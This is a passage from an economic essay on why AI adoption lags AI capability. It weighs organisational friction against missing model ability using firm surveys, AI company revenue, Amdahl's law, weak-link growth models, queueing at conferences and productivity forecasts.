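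The Census figure of 19.8% and this 21% measure almost unrelated things, even though the numbers are close. Annual reports are useful evidence because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But a company may leave out a useful application of AI if it is too small to interest shareholders.

Usage records measure AI use without asking people what they do. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. They measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces. Total output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among customers that had joined by June 2025, so roughly half the growth came from existing customers. Tokens are an imperfect measure of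 work because a newer model may write longer answers.

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks that make up each occupation. Its January 2026 edition found that in about 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. A task counts once it appears often enough in the conversations, even if most people in the occupation have never tried AI for it. The index is therefore better at showing where AI can help than how many workers use AI.

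| Source | What counts as use | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% of firms (April 2026) | How much the firm uses AI |
| OECD | Any use by a firm, mostly those with ten or more employees | About 20% of firms (2025) | The smallest firms, how much they use AI |
| *Firm Data on AI* | Any use the executive reports | About 70% of firms, 1.5 hours a week for executives | How long other employees use AI |
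| Yu and colleagues | Production use with an expected financial result | 21% of S&P 500 companies (2025) | Uses missing from annual reports |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Tokens produced | Up sevenfold in nine months | Other AI products, the value of the work |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations matched to job tasks | A quarter of tasks in 49% of occupations | Workers who don't use Claude |

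Evidence that AI has affected output is the weakest. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, and 40% reported cost savings below 10%. Bain concluded that AI had not yet delivered value. That seems too gloomy on this figure alone, since cutting costs by 8% would be a very good result for a company, but the figure shows that large savings are far from universal.

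### Users and revenue have grown much faster

By March 2026, roughly 800 million to one billion people were using large language models each week, according to estimates cited by the Australian Treasury (2026). OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster still. According to its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic took in only $41 million in 2023. Its revenue rose to $386 million the following year and then to $4.6 billion in 2025 (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

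*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The reported figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so growth slowed sharply in the third. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors not to expect comparable growth. Still, it had more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

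Revenue measures what customers spend, which may differ from what they gain. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, though the story is second-hand and may be exaggerated. Revenue also includes spending on experiments that firms later abandon.

Spending is also uneven. Employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Anthropic's enterprise product for work other than coding (Rijo 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the main AI tool cost $856 per developer per month. These are different groups of customers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with AI having become a major tool for programmers and a minor, inexpensive one for most other office workers.

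A small part of the economy can buy enormous amounts of AI while most firms buy little, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the surveys and the revenue. Anthropic counts 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, whereas the United States has millions of businesses.

The filing gives both friction and missing ability as reasons for slow uptake. It lists resistance to change inside organisations as an obstacle to growth. According to Franzen, it also warns that courts have not settled when an AI agent's actions legally bind the firm using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up with what agents produce. Rijo found warnings about fabricated answers, which are a failure of ability. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't infer from the list which obstacle matters most.

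### Would a capable AI be easier to take on than a new employee?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting what the models can't do. Companies hire people all the time, even though each one needs months to learn the job and some turn out to be bad at it. An AI with human-level abilities could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. A firm that had tested one copy could also add more without risking a bad hire. Patel therefore reasons that firms should adopt such an AI even faster than they hire people.

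Patel borrows part of the argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes points to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants, who immediately find a place in a new economy. An AI with general intelligence could do whatever they do to fit in.

Patel thinks AI is missing the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel agrees that it could be done, but notes that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks that depend on local knowledge. A person picks these up from a few words of feedback, so nobody has to build a training process for each.

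On this view, many integration costs result from missing ability. An organisation has to find documents, write instructions and build checks because the model cannot work out what a new colleague would. The definitions used so far count integration costs as friction, which works for today's systems. But an obstacle that disappears once the AI can learn differs from one that remains, such as a licensing law.

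The example of immigrants only partly supports Byrnes's argument. Even a highly skilled foreign doctor may need years to get a licence, and many work below their qualifications in the meantime. Employers also have established ways to hire people, supervise them and hold them responsible, which they lack for AI agents. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a careful firm may test the model for longer before running 500 copies. The comparison is still useful for unlicensed office work, where a skilled immigrant can become productive in weeks.

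Patel also argues that if models could do the same work as knowledge workers, companies would pay trillions of dollars for it. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI labs' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that.

That gap has narrowed quickly. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about 1/6,500 of that. At its third-quarter rate of about $67 billion a year, its revenue was 1/450.

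Revenue would also be a poor guide to AI's ability even if AI could do everything. In the earlier insurance example, the AI cost a thirtieth as much as a clerk. If AI did all $30 trillion of work at that discount, its sellers would earn $1 trillion. Patel's argument assumes that AI companies would capture a good part of the wages they replace, which competition between them makes doubtful. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because today's revenue is far below even $1 trillion.

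### Fast, but not infinitely fast

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive rejected the idea that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. He said that AI's abilities are growing exponentially and that its use is growing on a second, slightly later exponential. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly.

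His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is easy for a developer to set up, and there is no technical reason for developers at large companies to start later than those at startups. Yet startups adopt new features many months before, say, a large food distributor. At the larger company, the lawyers have to agree, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and senior managers have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then explain the plan to people two levels below them. Someone may also have to change access permissions or tell the model to rewrite an old program that checks code before release, which it can do once instructed.

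Amodei has an obvious interest in telling investors that the product is excellent and that only customers are slow to adopt it. But he conceded to Patel that Anthropic did not yet have anything like the "country of geniuses in a data center" he expects, and that models' unreliable use of ordinary computer programs was blocking deployment. He recalled that scores on one test of these skills had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in a little over a year.

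Patel's best evidence came from his own small business. He has spent years trying to hand text tasks to language models, such as picking the best clips from an interview transcript. He is keen to use AI and has no legal department to stop him. He still hires people because the models' work is perhaps a seven out of ten, and he cannot coach them to improve as he would an employee. Almost all of his delay in adopting AI must therefore come from missing ability.

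Amodei and Patel disagree most about how much of a job is written down. Amodei observed that programmers rarely complain that Claude Code hasn't worked at their company for a year, since it can read the code and learn what it needs in one sitting. Patel replied that code is unusual because the project's files act as a memory, whereas a video editor builds up an understanding of an audience over six months and little of it is on paper. Ford's inspection systems also ran into the problem of unwritten knowledge.

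Amodei thought longer inputs might supply most of this knowledge, and that there was a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two. Patel had estimated in his essay that it would take five to ten years for models to learn on the job as well as people do.

### What models have learned since

Models have improved a great deal since that exchange. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held throughout the year, time horizons were roughly three hours when Patel wrote his essay.

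Any argument that relies on the models of 2025 being weak is out of date, at least for programming. Demand grew at the same time, as Patel would predict. But the time horizon doesn't measure the ability he thinks is missing. METR gives a model a self-contained task with the information needed to do it. A system could complete programming tasks that take a person 27 hours and still be unable to learn an editor's tastes over six months. A firm may also need a success rate far above 50% before it stops checking the work.

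Epoch AI's test of models on its own everyday work comes closer to Patel's standard, and in November 2026 none of the six models met that standard. A 2026 study by Mertens and co-authors, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that leading models fell short of the average worker on most tasks. The study predates the current models, which probably fall short on fewer tasks. Both findings suggest that missing ability is still an important obstacle outside programming, though a smaller one than a year ago.

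### Three tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers can separate friction from missing ability by holding one fixed while the other varies. Existing data allow rough versions of three such comparisons.

| Comparison | What friction predicts | What missing ability predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in different firms | Large differences in use between firms doing similar work | Similar use in such firms | Large differences |
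| The same firm before and after a better model | Gradual growth as the firm adapts | A jump after the release | Many firms sped up at once, for unknown reasons |
| Coding and regulated fields | Regulated fields lag at equal ability | Fields where models are weak lag, whatever the rules | Coding leads, but many lightly regulated industries also lag |

Every ChatGPT Enterprise customer can use much the same system, but Chatterji and colleagues found large differences in when firms bought it and how much their staff used it. Among American public companies, buyers had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the rest. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt it. But larger adopters used it less per employee, so buying a licence evidently did not ensure that staff used it widely.

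Firms that had earlier spent more on management, sales and administration were also more likely to adopt AI, which would make sense if well-organised firms cope better with change. This pattern was weaker outside technology and research-heavy industries, where it might have been due to chance.

These comparisons exaggerate friction to the extent that firms do different work, since ChatGPT may be less useful to a quarry than to an advertising agency. The startup experiment described earlier avoids this problem because it compared randomly chosen groups with the same tools. Its result is the clearest evidence that something other than the model's ability was limiting its use, although the companies were tiny and had few of the committees Amodei mentions. Neither study could detect a missing ability that holds back every firm equally.

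Chatterji and colleagues found that firms' use of AI accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, including those that had joined in different years. If firms were mainly learning and reorganising, one would expect use to grow with the time since each firm signed up. The researchers concluded that the cause affected customers broadly, but did not identify it. A better model is an obvious candidate, but a redesigned product, looser usage limits or new annual budgets could have had the same effect. Use can jump without any gain in ability, as it did earlier when ChatGPT users switched to "thinking" models after OpenAI made the choice automatic.

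Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to customers disliking several of its models and being impressed by a rival's, though seasonal effects may have contributed. If he is right, buyers respond to quality within months. But switching between AI suppliers is much easier than adopting AI in the first place.

Even a clear jump in adoption after a new release would not show that friction was unimportant. The small insurer in the earlier example could save $21,500 a year on claims but would have to spend $600,000 on integration. A stronger model that also handled complaints and renewals might save it $300,000 a year. At the same integration cost, the insurer would recover its money in two years and would probably buy. An observer would conclude that missing ability had been the obstacle. But cutting the integration cost to $60,000 would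 have made the old model worth buying too, with a payback of 2.8 years. Since either change would have been enough, it makes little sense to ask whether friction or missing ability was the real cause.

More capable AI can also reduce friction directly. Amodei told Patel that some large companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, which they had not done for Anthropic's less striking products. Purchasing delays that look fixed may therefore shrink once managers think they are missing a lot by waiting.

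**Coding and regulated fields.** Few laws restrict who may write software, and AI has spread furthest there. Among S&P 500 companies in software and services, 77% had AI in production or deeper use in 2025. The figure for banks was 8%. On its own, this comparison would seem to blame regulation, but other industries complicate it:

| Industry | In production or deeper | Pilot only | No mention of current use |
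|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Health care equipment and services | 31% | 51% | 6% |
| Diversified financial firms | 29% | 61% | 2% |
| Retailing | 12% | 53% | 24% |
| Insurance | 9% | 61% | 4% |
| Banks | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| Food, beverages and tobacco | 0% | 57% | 29% |
| Materials | 0% | 37% | 37% |

The figures come from Yu and colleagues. The remaining companies were exploring AI. Health care companies face strict rules but were well ahead of retailers, which face fewer. Banks were mostly stuck at the pilot stage, as one might expect if model testing and examiners slow the move to production. But food companies, which don't face bank examiners, also had many pilots and nothing in production. The groups are also small, so the 8% of banks represents a single bank.

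Coding also differs from other work in ways unrelated to law. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, and AI companies have trained their models heavily on such tasks. Models are therefore strongest where the rules are lightest, so comparing industries cannot separate the effects of ability and regulation. Coding does show that light regulation isn't enough to bring results quickly, since the programmer studies found much larger gains in code than in released software.

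A better test would compare the same task under different rules. Utah has a waiver for prescription renewals, so researchers could compare its clinics with similar ones in a state that has kept its rules. They could also study how staff in regulated companies use AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that financial and tax tasks were especially common among ChatGPT users in finance and insurance. Staff in these industries evidently use AI for some of their specialist work, even if a bank would need much more testing before it let a model decide on loans.

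### Why the cause matters

Use of AI should rise as soon as a capable model arrives if missing ability alone explains the delay, but it could stay low for years afterwards if friction explains it. Amodei told Patel that he expected such a model within one to two years, but was much less certain when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. It might take another year or two, or even five, though he doubted that. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing power before it knows when the revenue will come. In his example, a company that bought enough for $1 trillion of annual revenue and earned $800 billion would go bankrupt.

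The wait for a capable model and the time a firm needs to prepare for it can overlap. Suppose a suitable model is two years away and a firm needs three years to tidy its records, agree who is responsible and retrain its staff. The firm will be ready in three years if it starts now, but in five if it waits for the model. Weak AI systems can therefore speed up the spread of stronger ones by giving firms a reason to start preparing earlier.

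The delay also depends on whether a firm has to integrate AI only once or again with each new model. A company that has already given ChatGPT access to its documents can often use a better version on the day OpenAI releases it. A bank that has to test each version, or a device maker whose approval covers only one version, faces part of the delay again every time. Faster progress could widen the gap for them between the best model available and the one they are using.

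## How far can a few slow steps hold back a whole economy?

If a bank needs four months to test each new AI model, it needs four months no matter how good the model is. Slow steps like this limit how much AI can speed up any process that includes them, and the limit is easy to calculate. With some changes, the same calculation applies to the output of a whole economy.

### The speed limit of a process

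Suppose a process takes a time T, and AI makes a share f of it k times faster. The unaffected part still takes (1 − f)T, and the faster part takes fT/k. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole process can become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors can speed up a computer only so much. If AI speeds up steps that take a fraction f of a process's original time, the whole process can become at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, however fast those steps become. AI that makes half of a process instant can at most double its speed, and AI that makes 90% of it instant can make it at most ten times as fast.

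A hypothetical drug needs four years of discovery, seven years of human trials and one year of regulatory review. These are round numbers, and real drugs vary widely.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| Discovery is instant | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery is instant and there is no review | 7 years | 1.71 |
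| Discovery is instant and trials take half as long | 4.5 years | 2.67 |

Once discovery is ten times faster, making it instant saves only another five months. But removing the review year matters more as discovery gets faster. With instant discovery, it cuts the total from 8 years to 7, a speed-up of 14%, compared with 9% when it cuts the original 12 years to 11.

In both cases, the reform still gets the drug to patients one year sooner, so the benefit per drug is the same. But if AI also doubles the number of good drugs, the reform gets twice as many to patients a year sooner.

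### One drug or many

The formula gives how long one drug takes, not how many drugs can be in trials at once. If 100 drugs enter seven-year trials every year, about 700 are in trials at any time and 100 finish each year. If AI supplied 1,000 a year, each would still take seven years, but after that 1,000 would finish each year. That would require ten times as many volunteers and trial staff and ten times the funding, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients.

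AI could also raise the number of successful drugs without more trials or faster ones. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped developers choose better drugs to test, and the failure rate fell to eight in ten, twice as many would reach patients.

A real case gives a better idea of which steps take years. Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug discovery company, announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Phase III trials are the large, late trials that regulators normally rely on when they decide whether to approve a drug. According to *AI Meets IPF*, an account of the project, AI identified the drug's biological target and designed the molecule.

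| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | About mid-2019 |
| Insilico chooses a molecule to develop | Early 2021 |
| Phase II trial begins in China | April 2023 |
| First Phase II results | November 2024 |
| First patient in Phase III | September 2026 |
| Approval, if things go well | 2029 or 2030 |

The last row is based on the lead investigator's estimate that approval will take another three to four years. Discovery took about 18 months of the ten or eleven years in total, so even instant discovery would have shortened the path by only about a seventh.

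But much of the remaining time went on work other than watching patients. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* describes a trial designed to assess the drug after 12 weeks of treatment. The first Phase III dose came 41 months after that trial started in China. Recruiting patients, analysing results, designing the next trial, agreeing it with regulators and funding it presumably took most of the difference. AI or better organisation could shorten some of that work, so the seven years of trials in the hypothetical example are not a fixed biological wait.

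The further testing still has a purpose. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reports that patients' lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over the 12 weeks in the group that did best. That is promising, but a small 12-week trial can't establish whether the benefit lasts.

### From one process to the whole economy

An economy is more flexible than a drug trial, because people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. At zero they can't do it at all, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When the elasticity is below one, total output stays finite even if output in some tasks is unlimited. At one or above, unlimited output in a single task would make total output unlimited.

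Economists often describe total output Y with the formula

Y = (f·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − f)·B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is output in the tasks that AI speeds up, B is output in all other tasks, f is the first group's initial share of spending and σ is the elasticity. A and B both start at 1. If σ is 0.5, every exponent becomes −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (f/A + (1 − f)/B)

If AI multiplies A by k and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/k), the same formula that gave the drug's speed-up. Unlimited output in half of all tasks therefore only doubles total output.

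This result depends on workers staying where they are. If AI can do everything in the first half of the economy and everyone who worked there moves to the other half, B doubles and total output quadruples. The table shows what happens when AI is less powerful, with workers initially divided equally between the two halves. In the right-hand column, they move to wherever they add most to total output.

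| Output per worker in the affected half | Total output if workers stay | Total output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.33 times | 1.37 times |
| 10 times as high | 1.82 times | 2.31 times |
| 100 times as high | 1.98 times | 3.31 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 4 times |

Barriers to workers changing jobs hardly matter when AI only doubles what a worker can produce, but they halve total output when AI's output is unlimited. Licensing rules, the cost of retraining and expensive housing near the available jobs could therefore hold back the economy more as AI improves, even if none of them gets any worse.

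The fourfold gain is optimistic, since it requires the newcomers to be as good at their new jobs as the people already there. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of difficulty in its model of AI's effects up to 2030.

### Weak links and economic growth

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that limit total output "weak links". For the case where workers don't move, they derive a general formula for the gain from unlimited output in some group of tasks:

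new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the group's share of the economy. They apply it to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would make the economy just under a fifth larger. The gain from cognitive work is 17 times as large at an elasticity of 0.75 as at 0.25.

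The low figure is based partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour, and partly on the history of computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

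This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years but weaker evidence about AI, which can do a much wider range of tasks. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 for their own model and note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. In their model, automation leads to more new ideas, which lead to more automation. The result depends mainly on how fast machines improve:

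| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity gain over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the existing trend in 2060 | Unlimited before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

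Unlimited income is a mathematical result rather than a forecast, but it shows how much depends on the last few tasks. In the slower scenario, however, whether machines can eventually do all tasks or only 97% of them makes almost no difference for 75 years.

The estimates of past automation are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, their figure for machines' advantage in American business would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026.

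In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Forecasters also disagree about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) says the highest growth in Jones and Tonetti's scenarios is 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than they allow. Someone who accepts the formula can still expect very fast growth if machines soon take over most of the weak links.

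In these simulations, workers move freely and firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. The model includes no delays for lawyers, committees or licences, so its weak links are tasks that machines do badly. A task that AI could do well but that the law reserves for people would limit output in the same way.

Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large economic gains have to wait until machines can do most of the essential tasks, but someone who wants to cause harm may need AI to be superhuman at only one task, such as writing software to attack the financial system. Weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers.

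### Do people become the bottleneck?

Cowen (2025), who is optimistic about the technology itself, argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he writes, the limit becomes how fast the FDA approves the drugs. His other examples include obstacles that aren't rules, such as energy shortages and employees who hate AI.

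Part of his argument comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth take up an increasing share of spending. Suppose again that AI raises output tenfold in half of the economy, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no workers moving between the halves. The slow half's share of spending rises from 50% to 91%. If AI then raises output in the fast half another tenfold, total output grows by only 9%, because most spending is in the slow half.

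Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his strict version, a team performs only as well as its worst member, so once AI is better than its human colleagues, further improvements to the AI are largely wasted.

In the economist Michael Kremer's original 1993 model, the bottleneck is milder. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole job goes right 35% of the time. If AI makes nine of the steps perfect, that rises to 90%, and all the remaining failures happen at the step a person still does.

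Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario. He also notes that American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year through centuries of new technology. This record is a fair reason for caution about extreme forecasts, but Jones and Tonetti's model, which they fitted to the same history of steady growth, still produces accelerating growth.

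The drug example is partly wrong, because the FDA has no yearly quota and most drugs fail in trials before their makers apply for approval. With ten times as many ideas, drug makers would probably run short of trial patients and money before the FDA ran short of reviewers. The broader argument also applies only to steps that people must perform. Cowen partly accepts this, since he makes an exception for specialised calculations in which AI doesn't have to work with anyone.

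Research on American firms gives his view some support. Economists have long wondered why growth stayed weak while the United States hired many more researchers. Nick Bloom and three co-authors concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, for example, now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If that fully explains the weak growth, millions of AI researchers are what the economy needs.

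*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington research organisation EIG, describes newer work in which Teresa Fort and co-authors disagree. They followed firms for more than four decades and found that research spending yields at least as many ideas per dollar as it used to. Firms are also about as good as before at turning ideas into growth, but something else was slowing them all at once.

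EIG suggests slower spread of ideas between firms, an ageing population and lobbying by large companies as possible causes, but Fort and her co-authors did not test these explanations. If Fort's team is right that a shortage of ideas was not the problem, many more ideas from AI may raise growth less than Bloom's result implies.

### Four slow industries

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado argued that housing, energy, transport and health are too important for the economy to grow quickly without them, and that rules and politics hold them back more than technology does. Better software can't build homes where land-use law forbids them, or supply electricity from a power plant that is waiting for a permit.

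In health, Dourado pointed to clinical trials, whose cost per patient had risen from about $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because of problems within the industry. He expected AI to transform the media, but that sector makes up only about 2% of the world economy.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* puts the four industries at over a third of American GDP. Suppose they make up 35% of the economy and AI never improves them, while output everywhere else becomes unlimited. If workers don't move between industries, the output formula implies that the economy would grow to 2.9 times its original size at an elasticity of 0.5, and 1.6 times at 0.3.

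An economy that nearly tripled over 20 years would grow by over 5% a year, more than double the recent American rate. Dourado's four industries are therefore enough to prevent unlimited growth, but not enough on their own to keep growth at its present rate.

For growth to stay low, AI must also have modest effects in the rest of the economy, which is quite possible. If AI doubled output everywhere else, the economy would be only about 1.5 times as large at an elasticity of 0.5. The four industries are also not completely frozen, since AI already reads scans and drives taxis. Governments may face more pressure to change the rules as the cost of keeping them rises.

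### Getting around the slow steps

A slow task limits the economy only while people need it. In the early 1950s, nobody knew how to nurse many more polio patients with the same number of nurses, but the polio vaccine then made most of that nursing unnecessary. New products could also remove the need for other slow work. For example, a drug might prevent a disease that now requires surgery, or good video meetings might replace business flights.

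Jones and Tonetti's model can represent such changes only in a limited way, because its list of tasks is fixed and an invention is a new procedure for an old task. Tilling the soil, for example, has always been a task for farmers, who did it first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The vaccine fits this scheme if the task is defined as keeping people free of polio, but not if it is defined as nursing polio patients.

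They also tried a version with new kinds of goods and report many of the same predictions. So new goods don't automatically remove the limit, and it matters whether an invention replaces a slow task or only adds another product.

New products may also have to go through slow steps of their own. More than a million American children took part in the 1954 trial of the polio vaccine. Even if an AI system had designed the vaccine in an afternoon, a government would still have needed something like that trial before it could responsibly offer the vaccine to everyone.

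Robots would remove a different set of bottlenecks. An article in The Gradient argued that growth was very unlikely to speed up greatly unless machines got better at manipulating the physical world. Its examples of what AI could not do are now old, but the economic logic still holds. If AI does only cognitive work and that is half of the economy, total output can at most double, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and no movement of workers to other tasks. If robots raise the automated share to 95%, the limit under the same assumptions is 20 times the original output.

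The remaining 5% would then be extremely valuable. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work might need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Some of this work needs a person only because customers want one, so better robots may not replace the people who do it.

Robots also don't remove legal limits. Waymo's cars already do physical work without a driver, and California still took them off its freeways. If a house takes two years to get planning permission and one year to build, a robot could cut construction to a week. By the speed-up formula, the whole project would finish only about 1.5 times faster.

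### When cheap output fills the queue

So far the slow steps have taken the same time however much work reaches them. In practice, they often get slower. Suppose an office can decide ten applications a month on average, and a of them arrive each month. If applications come at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory is that

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (10 − a) months

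With five applications a month, the average wait is about six days. With nine, it is a month, and a 10% increase from there, to 9.9, raises it to ten months. At ten or more, the queue grows without end. If AI leads to many more drug applications, the year of review in the earlier example could easily become several years unless regulators also become faster.

Theoretical computer science offers an early example. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and STOC's list of submitted papers has 1,665.

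The committee has 99 members, so this amounts to about 17 papers each, compared with eight if there had been 800. The committee also can't let the queue grow, because papers were due on 2 November 2026 and authors will get decisions on a fixed date, 1 February 2027. It has to spend less time on each paper, find more help or discourage some submissions.

STOC is trying all three to some extent. Reviewers may use AI to check proofs and earlier work, but people remain responsible for every decision. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. The STOC call for papers also requires authors to put their names on their papers, let the organisers publish them and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The video makes submitting slower for someone who doesn't understand their paper, which offsets some of the time AI saved.

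Submissions doubled despite these rules, and we can't tell how many there would have been without them. Other conferences have had similar increases. STOC's committee reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. Frances Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv, the largest website for posting papers before peer review, has also capped the number each person may submit.

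The surge in papers has been uneven. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, found signs of AI writing in a quarter to a half of new economics working papers by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers was growing substantially, but the growth varied between outlets, and his figures for submissions to conferences and journals were less dramatic. Queues may fill fastest in fields like theoretical computer science, where AI can produce the result as well as the text.

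AI could also shorten the queues it helps to fill. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI tools to improve the speed and quality of reviewing. A computer can check a fully formalised proof without human help, so reviewers may soon spend little time checking correctness. Someone still has to judge which of 1,665 papers deserve a place on the programme. The limit of five papers per author does not help with that, because it rules out a sixth paper regardless of its quality or who wrote it.

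## Do forecasts underestimate deployment frictions?

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how much people will use it. Forecasters rarely state the two guesses separately. An economist who expects AI with limited capabilities may publish the same growth figure as one who expects highly capable AI that firms adopt slowly.

### Where friction enters a forecast

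Some economists include friction as an explicit adoption rate. Daron Acemoglu did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the best-known low estimate. He started from earlier research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of American work, measured by pay. He then assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, and that it would cut the total cost of the work by about 14%. The gain in total factor productivity over the decade is roughly

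0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66%, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's forecast accounts for friction through the 23% figure, which comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, the MIT study of computer vision described earlier, and is probably too low for office work today. But even if he had assumed that firms would use AI for all of the affected work, he would have forecast a productivity gain of only about 2.9% in ten years, because he expected AI to be able to help with only a fifth of work and to save a modest amount on each task.

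Other forecasters base the lag they expect on how long earlier technologies took. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that many of the economists they surveyed expect AI to take a long time to raise productivity measurably, because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to do so.

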